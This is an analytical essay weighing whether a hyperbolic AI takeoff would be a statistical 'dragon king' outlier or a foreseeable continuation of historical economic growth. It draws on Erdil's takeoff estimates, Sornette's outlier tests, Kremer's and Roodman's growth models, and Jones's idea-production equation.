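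He also asked what would happen if AI sped up every part of research except the journal editors who approve the papers. Christiano answered that his prediction was about the output of the whole system, including its actual bottlenecks. If human gatekeepers limited the pace, research would never get twice as productive and his prediction would have failed. The continuous path would also lose its head start, which depends on early AI making research faster overall.

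### Erdil's estimates from 2022

Metaculus' *Hyperbolic takeoff*, an essay that the forecaster Ege Erdil wrote for a contest on that forecasting platform, tried to put a length on the passage itself. Erdil measured the output of AI, A, as a fraction of the world economy at the time. While people do the research, the growth of A depends on f, the share of world output spent on improving AI. Once AI can replace them, its own output counts too:

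dA/dt = k·f^r before AGI

dA/dt = k·(A + f)^r after AGI

He took r to be 1.5, from a fit to the history of world output, and estimated k from the AI industry. Revenue was about $50 billion in 2021, and he assumed $60 billion for 2022, with investment of about $100 billion. As shares of world output, revenue grew by 0.0001 a year on an investment of 0.001, which makes k about 3. He compared this with a k of about 0.05 for the same equation fitted to human history, which makes AI a hundred times as fast, to the nearest power of ten.

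Erdil then supposed that AGI arrived suddenly and that the world immediately put its entire output into improving it. With A starting at 1, the time from AGI to the singularity, his term for the blow-up, is 1/((r−1)k) = 1/(0.5 × 3) years, or eight months. World output first doubles after about 70 days. Erdil read this as moderately strong evidence against the singularity following AGI by only a month, provided that AGI came soon.

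Nobody could spend all of world output this way, since the prices of chips, power and skilled labour would soar. He thought 10% to 20% was the practical limit. For that share of the economy at the time, the formula gives about a year and a half to two years. The eight-month figure becomes realistic only after the economy has doubled two or three times, which he associated with AGI arriving between 2060 and 2080.

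In this model, the transition is shorter if AGI arrives later, because a larger economy can give AGI more resources from the start. Erdil ran simulations to account for uncertainty in his inputs. The median was three months, with a quarter of the runs below about one month and a quarter above a year. These figures roughly tripled when he replaced his own estimates of the size of the economy at AGI with the Metaculus community's.

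*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* also links an early start to a slow, continuous takeoff. It argues that the world should accept an earlier start in exchange for a longer takeoff, because time during a takeoff is more valuable than time before it. The takeoff could then end sooner and still leave more time to react, a possibility that can't be expressed if "faster" means both ending sooner and leaving less time to react.

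Erdil's inputs came from 2021 and 2022, and at least one was wrong even then. He had estimated the total cost of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, at $100 million to $1 billion by multiplying the cost of its final training run by 10 to 100. A commenter replied that OpenAI didn't have a billion dollars to spend, and recalled that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had given a total of about $20 million. The commenter thought a multiplier of two or three was more sensible, because developers now did a few small pilot runs before one large one. On those figures, AI models earned more than they cost, whereas Erdil had thought they earned somewhat less. Erdil said he should have checked with the commenter first, but defended a higher figure because researchers' time costs money too.

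The correction doesn't directly affect the eight-month estimate, which he had calculated from totals for the whole industry. Those totals are also a weak point, because they include a lot of software far from the research frontier. If only a third of the $100 billion had gone into the work that produced the revenue growth, k would be about five times as large and the estimate would fall to a month and a half.

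To model a gradual transition, Erdil let the exponent rise as AI took over more of the research. In most of these simulations, people could see AGI coming a year or two ahead, and the economy typically grew by 30% to 70% in the year before the singularity. He gave a 95% probability that AGI would have a big effect on economic growth years before the singularity, 75% that world output would double in eight years before it doubled in two, and 50% that it would double in four years before it doubled in one, which is Christiano's test for a "slow" takeoff. Erdil hadn't expected the two doubling tests to give different results in his simulations.

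## What makes an extreme event a dragon king

Whether a takeoff is a dragon king depends on how it compares with smaller events of the same kind. The definition doesn't include speed, so a takeoff could qualify whenever it happened and however long it lasted.

The comparison usually starts from a power law, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in minimum size makes events rarer by the same factor, 10^μ, where μ is the exponent. Sornette gives a μ of about 2/3 for California earthquakes, with size measured roughly by energy, so earthquakes with at least ten times the energy are about five times as rare. Many researchers infer from such patterns that one mechanism produces events of every size. On this view, a great earthquake starts the same way as a small one but keeps growing.

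Sornette thinks some extreme events break the pattern. His account of them combines three conditions:

- **Size.** The event lies beyond the tail (the upper end of the size distribution) that fits its smaller relatives.
- **Mechanism.** Something amplified the event that was not fully active in its smaller relatives.
- **Precursors.** The amplification left detectable signs beforehand.

### How the conditions come apart

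An event can be much larger than all the others by chance, without the special mechanism that would make it a dragon king. If sizes follow a power law exactly, the chance that the largest event is at least ten times the size of the second largest is 10^−μ, however many events there are. With a μ of 2/3, that is about 22%.

A special mechanism can also operate without producing an obvious outlier. Sornette and Ouillon describe a study by Peters, Christensen and Neelin in which rain events follow a power law up to a certain size. Larger events are rarer than the law predicts because the atmosphere holds only so much water. Hurricanes aren't outliers above the power law, but they draw energy from the warm sea and sustain themselves for days or weeks, while ordinary cloud clusters fall apart. They also make the largest rain events much more common than they would otherwise be. Sornette and Ouillon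 accept hurricanes as dragon kings, though the overall distribution hides their special status.

Dragon kings can also lack precursors. Sornette and Ouillon say that if a system's size alone controls its largest events, those events may arrive at random times. One could then estimate how often they happen, but not when the next one will come. Li and colleagues include outside shocks among the mechanisms that produce dragon kings, such as the meteorite that wiped out the dinosaurs. Nothing among the dinosaurs could have given warning of the impact. Including outside shocks is hard to reconcile with the same paper's description of dragon kings as events that a system generates from within.

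Sornette and Ouillon define dragon kings as events from a different population, in both a quantitative and a mechanistic sense. This seems to require both unusual size and a different mechanism, yet they count hurricanes as dragon kings even though hurricanes fail the simple test of size. A different mechanism is therefore the best candidate for the defining condition. Unusual size is then evidence of such a mechanism, which may or may not produce precursors.

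The mechanism only has to be less than "fully active" in smaller events, and there is no general rule for how much less.

### Black swans again

Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, present the dragon king as a direct refutation of the claim that black swans characterise most systems. By "black swan" they mean a huge event that comes from the same power law as the small ones and differs from them only in size. Taleb defines the term by what an observer could have foreseen. The two definitions can conflict, as *Power law scaling and "Dragon-Kings" in distributions of intraday financial drawdowns* (2014), which Sornette co-wrote, points out. If we know the power law, we can estimate how often its most extreme events will happen, so they aren't strictly black swans by Taleb's definition.

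An event can be both a dragon king and a black swan in Taleb's sense. Sornette says that most people, and economists in particular, often fail to foresee stock market crashes. A crash that grew out of a feedback loop would be a dragon king for everyone, but a black swan only for those who hadn't noticed the loop. A great earthquake drawn from a well-known power law might be neither, even though nobody could predict when it would happen.

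### Cities, materials and markets

In many countries, city sizes follow a power law with μ close to 1, known as Zipf's law. The usual explanation is that cities grow in proportion to their size, at rates that vary randomly. Sornette reports that French cities fit the pattern well except for Paris, which is several times too large. He attributes this to centuries of centralised government, which kept increasing the capital's importance.

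Paris became an outlier over many years and hasn't collapsed. If it is a dragon king, then dragon kings can form gradually and can last.

In the composite materials that Sornette describes, sensors pick up the sound of small cracks, whose energies follow roughly the same power law at every stage before the outsized final break. Sornette and Ouillon cite similar experiments on rock by Lei, who identified two ways such a break could happen. Many small cracks can link up at an accelerating rate, or one crack can grow past the point where it becomes hard to stop. Whether a system produces dragon kings can also be a matter of degree, since in a computer model by Amitrano, the unusually large breaks appeared gradually as he raised the material's internal friction and it became more brittle.

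Sornette's third case depends on how one divides time. Daily gains and losses on the Dow Jones index from 1896 to 2000 show no obvious outliers. But suppose the market falls by 10% on three days in a row. By his figures, the Nasdaq falls that much in one day about once in 1,000 trading days. If the days were independent, three such falls in a row would happen about once in a billion trading days, or four million years. Crashes of this size have happened many times within decades, so the days can't be independent.

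He therefore treats the whole fall, from a peak to the next low, as one event called a "drawdown". About 99% of Nasdaq drawdowns fitted a single curve. At the 99.9% confidence level, he and Anders Johansen rejected the hypothesis that the remaining few came from the same distribution. Across the markets they studied, two-thirds of the outliers were crashes that followed large bubbles. That supports the idea of a special mechanism, but the other third need some other explanation.

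### The run-up and the event that ends it

Sornette mainly links feedback to dragon kings through equations whose solutions reach infinity at a finite date. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar under a constant pull F. Damage shrinks the bar's cross-section, which increases the stress σ, the force per unit of area on the remaining material. Higher stress speeds up the damage, which raises the stress further.

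In their model, the cross-section shrinks at a rate of σ^n, where n is positive. Since the cross-section equals F/σ, it follows that

dσ/dt = σ^(n+2)/F

This is the equation for a hyperbolic takeoff, dA/dt = kA^r, with stress in place of capability, k = 1/F and r = n + 2. The stress would become infinite at a finite time, t*, and the bar breaks.

The real stress never reaches infinity. Li and colleagues say that extreme events occur instead, and they call dragon kings "the large final events of a non-sustainable dynamics". The dragon king here is the snap that ends the rise in stress, not the rise itself.

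The same goes for markets. Prices may accelerate for months or years in a bubble, but the crash is the outlier among drawdowns. One can happen without the other. Sornette says his method predicts the end of bubbles but "not the crashes per se", because a bubble may end in a plateau or a slow decline.

The literature isn't consistent about this, though, and some of its dragon kings are things that grew. Paris is a dragon king because of its growth, which hasn't come to a dramatic end. Sornette also reports outliers among runs of gains in the shares of 30 large American companies. Sornette and Ouillon discuss a study by Golosovsky and Solomon of the citations of 418,438 physics papers from the 1980s. The dragon kings were papers with more than about 1,500 citations, which didn't fit the power law that described less-cited ones. Their citations had grown more steadily than those of ordinary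 papers, for which luck played a larger part.

Calling a hyperbolic takeoff a dragon king could therefore mean that the growth of AI capability would itself be an outlier, or that the growth would end in an outlier event. These claims are separate, since a takeoff might raise capability a millionfold and then level off without a disaster, while a much smaller rise might end in one.

### How the tests work

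Pisarenko and Sornette (2011), in *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions*, set out two tests for outliers. The "DK-test" compares the gaps between events:

1. Rank the events by size, keep the largest 20 or 30, and take the logarithm of each size.
2. Measure the gap between each event and the next one down. Under a power law, the gap below the event of rank k averages 1/(kμ), so gaps tend to be widest at the top.
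3. Multiply each gap by its rank k. Every adjusted gap now has the same average, 1/μ.
4. Divide the average adjusted gap of the suspected dragon kings, whose number is fixed in advance, by the average for the rest.

If all the events came from one power law, the result, T, should be around 1. A much larger value suggests a dragon king. The test doesn't require an estimate of μ, because μ cancels out.

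For one suspect among 20 events, the probability of getting a value of at least T by chance is (1 + T/19)^−19. This falls to 10%, the threshold Pisarenko and Sornette use, when T is about 2.4. The table gives the corresponding sizes, assuming that the other 19 adjusted gaps average exactly 1/μ.

| Exponent μ | Example | Chance that the largest event is at least 10 times the second | Ratio of largest to second needed to pass the test |
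|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | energy of Californian earthquakes | 22% | 39 |
| 1 | cities under Zipf's law | 10% | 12 |
| 1.5 | British cities | 3% | 5 |

Dragon kings are hardest to identify where ordinary events already vary most in size.

The other test, the U-test, involves fitting a power law to the events without the suspected dragon kings, then calculating how likely an event as large as a suspect would be under that law. Pisarenko and Sornette applied it to the 194 British cities with more than about 50,000 people. Under the law fitted to the other 193, there is a 9.8% chance that the largest city would be as big as London, so London narrowly passed at their 10% threshold. It also passed the DK-test, provided they compared it with at least five of the gaps below it.

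Their results for other countries were mixed. Moscow and St Petersburg passed the DK-test but not the U-test, and they noted that a power law didn't fit Russian cities very well anyway. They found no dragon kings in Germany or the United States, but Paris qualified as one among French agglomerations.

These results are fairly weak. A 10% threshold would produce a false dragon king in about one country in ten, even if every country followed a power law perfectly. For the U-test, the suspected dragon kings were also chosen by looking at the graph, and finding a suspicious gap is less surprising the more freely one can search for it.

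Sornette's own group later added further warnings. According to Li and colleagues, the DK-test is badly affected by "masking", where one outlier hides another, and by "swamping", where the test flags an ordinary event because it lumps it together with real outliers. Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, recommend other methods. They report significant outliers in data on financial crashes, nuclear accidents, stock returns, epidemic deaths and city sizes, but they also found that such tests are highly sensitive to the distribution assumed for ordinary events.

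A few dozen observations may be enough for these tests, but a takeoff that hasn't happened has no size to put into the formula. The tests also treat the smaller events as independent draws from one distribution, and successive points on a growth curve aren't independent, because each level builds on the one before. Even a perfect record of AI capability up to the present would therefore be the wrong kind of sample for judging a future takeoff. One would need a reference population of separate events, and would have to argue that they are smaller versions of a takeoff.

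### Objections to the fitted tail

Janczura and Weron (2011) make the main statistical criticism in *Black swans or dragon kings?* They calculated how far the largest observations should stray from a fitted curve by chance, then checked whether the real ones strayed further. Their data included 1,543 Nasdaq drawdowns from 1971 to 2000, nearly the same set that Johansen and Sornette had used.

When they fitted a stretched exponential (a curve with a somewhat fatter tail than an ordinary exponential) to all the drawdowns, nearly all of the largest 10% were outliers. When they fitted one only to the largest 10%, excluding the top 1%, even the worst crashes weren't outliers. They concluded that "dragon kings are a model dependent feature".

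They found the same pattern in insurance losses from American catastrophes between 1990 and 2004. An earlier fit to the whole range of losses had made Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake look like outliers. When they fitted a power law to the tail, these two events and the attack on the World Trade Center all fell within the range expected by chance.

Their simulations show that fitting the wrong curve can produce many false outliers. They drew samples of 1,000 values from pure power laws, fitted a stretched exponential to the tail of each sample and tested whether the fourth-largest value was an outlier. At the 95% level, the test should have flagged about 5% of the samples, but it flagged more than half. When they fitted a power law, the right family of curve, to the same part of the tail, the test flagged only about half as many samples as it should have, and they needed samples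 of 5,000 values to correct this.

Sornette and Ouillon replied that if the largest 10% of events form a population of their own, there should be no outliers among them. In their view, Janczura and Weron had shown that drawdowns follow two regimes, with dragon kings making up the upper one. They also pointed out that the critics still found dragon kings in Australian electricity prices with their stricter method, though hardly any in German ones.

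The reply is partly fair, but it changes the claim. Johansen and Sornette started with a few exceptional crashes outside a curve that fitted 99% of drawdowns. One per cent of Janczura and Weron's sample is about 15 events, but the upper regime contains about 150. A group that large could mean that the original curve was a poor choice and that a single, heavier-tailed one would fit all the data, as Janczura and Weron suspect. The shape of the distribution can't show which explanation is right, so the case for two populations needs evidence that different mechanisms produced them.

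The dispute over earthquakes is similar. Some seismologists believe that certain faults repeatedly break along their whole length, producing large "characteristic" earthquakes more often than the usual power law predicts. In one study of the area around Parkfield, California, from 1972 to 2009, the law predicted that the largest earthquake would have a magnitude of about 5.65, but one in 2004 reached 5.95.

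Sornette and Ouillon call this conclusion "highly controversial". They cite Main and Naylor, who warn that a power law can easily produce a largest event ten times the size of the second, whereas the Parkfield earthquake had only about twice the predicted energy. The study area also matched the area of that earthquake's aftershocks, so many of the smaller events in the study may have been consequences of the large one. Parkfield earthquakes were also less regular than some had hoped. The 2004 earthquake came more than ten years after the end of the 95% range that researchers had calculated from six earlier ones. Sornette and Ouillon conceded that there was no irrefutable evidence of dragon kings among earthquakes.

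Li and colleagues returned to the subject in 2024 and showed that an event can be an outlier in one reference population but not in a wider one. They plotted the earthquakes around China's magnitude 8 Wenchuan earthquake of 2008, using five distances and three lengths of time. By eye, Wenchuan was an outlier in every combination except the largest, which covered 30 years and a radius of 2,000 kilometres.

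An ordinary extreme event can also be mistaken for a dragon king. Sornette and Ouillon criticise an analysis of Colorado River floods that added two ancient or historic floods, one of them more than 1,200 years old, to 42 years of measurements. The largest flood in a thousand years will naturally dwarf those of a few decades, even if they all have the same cause.

Li and colleagues now put more weight on mechanism. In computer simulations, some ruptures stop by themselves at magnitudes of no more than about 6 to 6.5, while others keep spreading until they meet a strong barrier. This would give large earthquakes a distinct origin, but it is not yet clear whether the two kinds can be separated in earthquake records. In an outside review, *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*, Marković and Gros (2013) take the idea of dragon kings seriously but say that their rarity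 makes them hard to tell from ordinary large events.

Experiments can provide evidence that curve fitting can't. Sornette describes one by Osorio and colleagues, who gave rats a drug that causes seizures by strengthening the coupling between neurons. In nine rats on a fairly low dose, the energies of the seizures followed a power law. In nineteen on the highest dose they could tolerate, there was also an excess of very large seizures, as Sornette's theory of strongly coupled systems had predicted. Identifying the excess still requires a fitted curve, but the researchers produced it by strengthening the suspected mechanism. Sornette notes that this would be hard to do with the Earth's crust.

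## The case for calling a hyperbolic takeoff a foreseeable trend

The longest record against which to compare a takeoff is that of human population and output. Both have grown at a rising percentage rate over thousands of years. If a single process produced that whole rise and would also produce a takeoff, then the takeoff belongs with its predecessors, however extreme it looks. The argument goes like this:

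1. For most of history, one feedback loop drove growth. More output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output.
2. AI that can do research closes the same loop with machines in place of people, so output again buys more researchers.
3. The law of growth otherwise stays as it was.
4. A takeoff would therefore lie on the curve that history was already following, and anyone who knew the curve could have foreseen it.

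Christiano holds a view of this kind. *Modelling Continuous Progress* quotes him calling AI "just another, faster step in the hyperbolic growth we are currently experiencing". On his view, the growth rate would rise further, but neither it nor output would jump.

### Kremer's population model

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a simple model of the loop from two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows until income per person falls back to the level at which births and deaths balance, so better technology eventually produces more people rather than richer ones. The second is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everybody can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, which doubles the growth rate of technology. Since population keeps pace with technology,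 population's growth rate doubles too. If A is population, then dA/dt = kA², so r is 2.

Kremer tested the model on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. The annual population growth rate rose by about 0.52 percentage points for every billion people alive. When he estimated the exponent r from the data, he got values between 1.9 and 2.4, though he warned that nearby values fit the data almost equally well.

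The table applies the simple rule of 0.52% per billion to some of his figures.

| Year | Population | Annual growth by the rule | Annual growth in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.002% | 0.005% |
| 4000 BC | 7 million | 0.004% | 0.07% |
| 1000 BC | 50 million | 0.03% | 0.14% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.85% | 0.83% |
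| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 2.3% | 1.8% |

The rule fits well for most of the period from 1500 to 1960, but in 4000 BC population was growing almost twenty times as fast as the rule predicts. This hardly affects Kremer's fit, because the gap in growth rates is less than a tenth of a percentage point. It matters more for the claim that one law covers the arrival of farming, and it is consistent with AI Impacts' finding that output accelerated unusually sharply in the same period. Kremer suggests that biological evolution and the settlement of new land may explain the faster early growth.

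Kremer's best evidence for the mechanism comes from geography. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people have more ideas, the regions with the most land, and so the most people to begin with, should have advanced furthest by the time Columbus restored contact. By 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.03. Tasmania was about as thinly populated as Australia but had fewer tools, and its people had lost the ability to make bone ones. Nobody was left on Flinders Island. Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with population, the chance of the regions ending up in this order would be 1 in 120.

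Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in the quality of their land. When Kremer set the model to match the Old World, it also gave the Americas too low a population density, 0.06 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the estimate. So the comparison is decent evidence that the loop existed, but it does little to establish the exact exponent.

### Roodman's random histories

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a similar curve to world output and allowed for chance. His series begins in 10,000 BC with output of $1.6 billion, which is four million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year, and ends in 2019 with $73.6 trillion (all in 1990 dollars). In his model the growth rate at any moment is the sum of:

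- a part that rises with output, as in kA^(r−1)
- a constant drift, which allows for things like decay
- a random shock.

Because growth depends on the level of output, a shock affects all later growth. If a plague delays one invention, every invention after it comes later too.

He estimated r at 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that exponent, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. If the fitted model is correct, the chance that output never blows up, starting from its 2019 level, is about 1 in 10^69.

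*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a companion essay, uses the model to simulate twenty histories that all start in 10,000 BC and differ only by chance. Growth explodes in one by 3000 BC, while in others it still hasn't by AD 5000. The real series stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of such simulations. So even if the model is right, someone in 10,000 BC could have foreseen an explosion of growth but not its date to within several thousand years.

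Roodman also argues that acceleration is easier to explain than steady growth. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output per generation. It reinvests enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. Reinvesting in the same way then adds 4 to each input, which triples them from 2 to 6 and raises output ninefold, to 36. The next generation's output is 1,764. To get steady growth from a standard model, economists have to assume that something important, usually technology or population, grows at a fixed rate regardless of output.

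At most, the trend argument makes the curve's climb foreseeable, because two models can produce similar climbs and opposite outcomes afterward. Roodman takes up a remark by Anders Johansen and Sornette, who had fitted such curves themselves, that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". In one of his simulations, he let economic activity use up natural resources. Output still exploded, but this exhausted the resources and output then collapsed to zero.

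### The final burst as part of the tail

There is also a statistical version of the argument, which needs no economics. On a hyperbola, the time left before blow-up is 1/((r−1)g), where g is the current growth rate. So growth is above some rate G only during the last 1/((r−1)G) years. If the record starts when growth is g₀, the whole stretch lasts 1/((r−1)g₀) years. Dividing one by the other gives

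share of time with growth above G = g₀/G

The exponent r cancels out, so the growth rates of any hyperbola follow a power law with μ = 1 when sampled evenly in time. Zipf's law for cities has the same exponent.

Take r = 2 and growth that starts at 2% a year. The blow-up is then 50 years away.

| Growth above | Time left | Share of the 50 years | Output so far, on the hyperbola | Output so far, at a steady 2% |
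|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 5 years | 10% | 10 times | 2.5 times |
| 200% | 6 months | 1% | 100 times | 2.7 times |

Growth in the last six months is at least a hundred times the normal rate, which makes it an outlier compared with a steady exponential, but it is what one would expect from a power law given the hyperbola's own history. Pisarenko and Sornette's DK-test supports the power-law reading. Suppose someone measures growth once a year and takes the last reading a year before the blow-up. The readings, counting back, are 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and so on. Comparing the gap between the top two readings with the next 19 gaps gives a test statistic of about 0.7, while a dragon king would require at least 2.4.

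This looks like a strong result, but it proves much less than it seems to.

As on any growth curve, the yearly readings aren't independent draws, and here each one is higher than the last. So g₀/G is the share of time that growth is above G on a known path, and it can't serve as the probability that next year's growth will exceed G. In the example, growth has no chance of exceeding 20% for the first 45 years and is certain to exceed it after that.

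An observer at the 2% stage also has no data from the tail, and the final burst looks ordinary only in a sample that includes it. If growth had climbed from 0.1% to 2% along the same curve, the observer would have 950 years of data, none with growth above 2%. Every year of faster growth would lie in the 50 still to come. The record would be the same if growth were about to level off at 2% for good.

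The end of any smooth path fits the distribution of that path's own growth rates. If the growth rate rose by the same number of percentage points every year, the rates would be spread evenly, with no long tail, and the last one would still fit. The power law restates the hyperbola, so it can't be evidence that growth is hyperbolic. Fast growth is also rare only if growth is sampled once per year rather than once per doubling, because with r = 2 the growth rate takes 3.3 doublings to go from 2% to 20% and another 3.3 to go from 20% to 200%.

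The derivation shows that if a hyperbola correctly describes the takeoff from beginning to end, the last stretch isn't a dragon king just because it is fast. Calling it one requires showing that a different mechanism was at work.

### Hanson's growth modes

The hyperbola may not be the right description. Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, instead divides economic history into hunting, farming and industry, each with its own steady exponential growth rate (*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, 1998).

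The simplest version of the idea adds exponentials together. Suppose one activity grows by 0.1% a year, and another starts out a thousand times smaller but grows by 4% a year. After 50 years, the total is growing by 0.13% a year and the fast activity is still barely visible. It overtakes the slow one after about 177 years. By year 300, the total is growing by 4% a year, and it stays at that rate. Growth speeds up greatly without a jump, but there is no blow-up date, and the acceleration stops once the faster activity has taken over.

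Hanson (1998) put the economy's current doubling time at 15 years in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short summary of the work. He wrote that, if history is a guide, a faster mode might begin within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. According to Roodman, the 2000 version suggests a doubling time of days.

Over a long enough period, a series of growth modes, each faster than the last, looks like a hyperbola. Suppose each mode lasts for ten doublings and grows a hundred times as fast as the one before. The growth rate then rises a hundredfold for every 1,024-fold increase in output, and a hyperbola fitted to the series has an r of about 1.7. If the modes went on forever, the transitions between them would converge on a finite date. The two accounts differ between transitions. On a hyperbola the growth rate keeps rising, so a forecaster can see the takeoff coming,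 whereas within a mode it stays constant until a new activity is already large, and total output gives almost no sign of the change beforehand.

The record since 1700 looks more like steps. Roodman refitted his model to the data before each date and checked where the next figure fell among the simulated paths. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. All four figures since 1990 were low. If one law with random shocks had produced the series, the highs and lows should be scattered. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. Kremer's results for population were less clear. He found no significant break in 1800 with all his data, but he could find one when he stopped at 1960.

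Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* leaves open whether modern growth resulted from continuous acceleration or from a fundamentally new mode. If it was a new mode, another could follow, so a takeoff would be foreseeable in a weaker sense, as a fourth mode. But three modes give only two transitions to extrapolate from, and we can't tell from either what activity the next mode would be based on.

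### How much the ancient data can bear

Most of the early figures for world output are population estimates multiplied by an assumed income. Roodman used $400 a person for 10,000 BC. For the gaps between Angus Maddison's income estimates before 1500, he assumed that income rose along with population. Hanson based his modes on a series by DeLong (1998), who estimated early incomes from the relation between income and population growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Roodman doubts that this relation held when nearly everyone lived at subsistence.

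The population figures are uncertain as well. One widely used database gives an uncertainty of 100% for 10,000 BC, 75% for AD 1 and 25% for 1700. Estimates from different sources seldom differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems because, as Roodman points out, scholars have copied and adjusted one another's numbers.

Kremer gives good reasons to think the basic trend survives errors in the population data. Random errors should hide acceleration, because undercounting the population in one century makes growth into the next look too fast, so small populations appear to grow faster than they did. Early growth must also have been very slow. Going from 4 million people in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1 takes growth of 0.037% a year. Starting from 8 million would lower that to 0.031%, and both rates are far below the 2% of the 1960s.

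Roodman tested how far his results depend on the early figures:

| Change to the data | r | Median blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| None (preferred version) | 1.55 | 2047 |
| Early output lower | 1.49 | 2050 |
| Early output higher | 1.62 | 2043 |
| Start in one million BC | 1.63 | 2041 |
| Start in one million BC, with annual figures after 1950 | 1.52 | 2060 |

So the acceleration holds up under these checks, and the date moves by about a decade. But the checks only shift the early figures up or down together, or add more early figures. They don't test for errors in the timing of early growth, and that timing would distinguish a smooth hyperbola from a series of steps.

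### The slowdown since the 1960s

The hyperbola that von Foerster and colleagues fitted in 1960 had world population becoming infinite in 2026, but population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Output has also fallen behind its curve, though by less. A hyperbola with r = 1.55 that ends in 2047 would have grown by about 5% a year between 2000 and 2019, whereas actual output doubled, which is 3.6% a year. At that rate, the formula for the time left gives 50 years from 2019, which puts the blow-up at about 2069. If growth stays at 3.6%, that date will move a year later every year.

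Defenders of the trend can explain the slowdown in population growth with the fuller version of Kremer's model. In that version, population takes time to respond to better technology, so incomes rise once technology improves fast enough. Kremer assumes that people have fewer children when they become rich enough, so population growth falls because of prosperity rather than a shortage of food or land.

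*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of Roodman's, makes a similar point about output. If ideas get harder to find, steady growth requires an exponentially growing population, so models with this feature give no reason to expect growth to have risen since 1880. The same models produce super-exponential growth if extra output once again leads to extra people, and AI could do the work of those people. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* describes how, once machines can do most human work, more capital produces more output, which pays for more capital.

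A critic can object that explosive growth depends on a conveniently chosen parameter value. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points out that in the simplest such model, where output depends on capital raised to some power, growth explodes if the power is above 1 and eventually fades if it is even slightly below. Roodman would answer that steady growth requires an even more precise value. With his illustrative settings, growth still explodes even if ideas become much harder to find than recent American data suggest. However, those settings assume that output feeds back into population, capital and technology, and the feedback to population has largely stopped.

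Roodman thinks the slowdown could be permanent or a pause of about a century. Earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation.

These replies successfully defend the mechanism, but I don't think they defend the curve. If rich societies stopped turning extra output into extra people some decades ago, the feedback loop has been broken since then. AI would restore it on a date that depends on when machines can replace researchers, and we can't infer that date from the history of population and output. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares using output to predict when AI will arrive with using global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn, since both try to predict a cause from its effect.

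There is also little reason to expect the restored loop to run at its old speed. In Erdil's units, k is the growth rate of an economy of today's size, so his two values of k imply that output grows by 5% a year on the historical curve and by 300% a year if AI takes over and the whole economy goes into improving it. Even if the second figure is ten times too high, growth would leave the historical curve when AI took over, and the premise that the law of growth otherwise stays the same would be false.

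Someone can still expect rapid growth without believing in any single law. On what Coefficient Giving calls the ignorance perspective, it would be rash to rule out another acceleration, because growth has sped up greatly over history and nobody fully understands why. This argument holds even if the ancient data are bad or Hanson's modes are right, and despite the recent slowdown. But it only supports giving a takeoff some probability, not the much stronger claim that past growth already implied one.

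## The case for calling it an outlier produced by a new mechanism

The trend argument breaks down where AI takes over research, because the law of growth would change at that point. The case for calling a takeoff an outlier starts from the same change:

1. While people do the research, AI improves at most exponentially, because the number of researchers doesn't depend on how good AI is.
2. Once AI does the research, every improvement in AI adds to the research workforce. If this outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, the feedback exponent r passes 1.
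3. The mechanism that then drives growth was absent, or nearly absent, while people did the research.
4. An extreme event with such an amplifying mechanism is a dragon king, so the takeoff would be one.

None of this requires a jump in capability.

### How the exponent passes 1

The second premise comes from Jones's equation for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency with which AI uses computing power, L is the number of researchers and δ is each researcher's productivity. Because researchers duplicate work (λ), doubling their number raises their output by only 41% if λ is 0.5. Because ideas get harder to find (β), each doubling of A with the same researchers divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β, which halves the rate if β is 1.

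As long as the researchers are people, L doesn't depend on A. If their number is fixed, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, and A's percentage growth slows. Steady exponential progress takes an ever larger workforce. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, A's growth rate settles at λn/β.

Now suppose AI does the research. The amount of AI labour is the computing power available, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

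dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, r = 1 + λ − β. The λ appears because a gain in efficiency now also enlarges the workforce. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is larger than β.

For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, automation raises the exponent from 0.5 to 1.3. If λ is only 0.4, the exponent rises only to 0.9, and progress still slows down eventually even though AI does all the research. So full automation isn't enough to establish the second premise.

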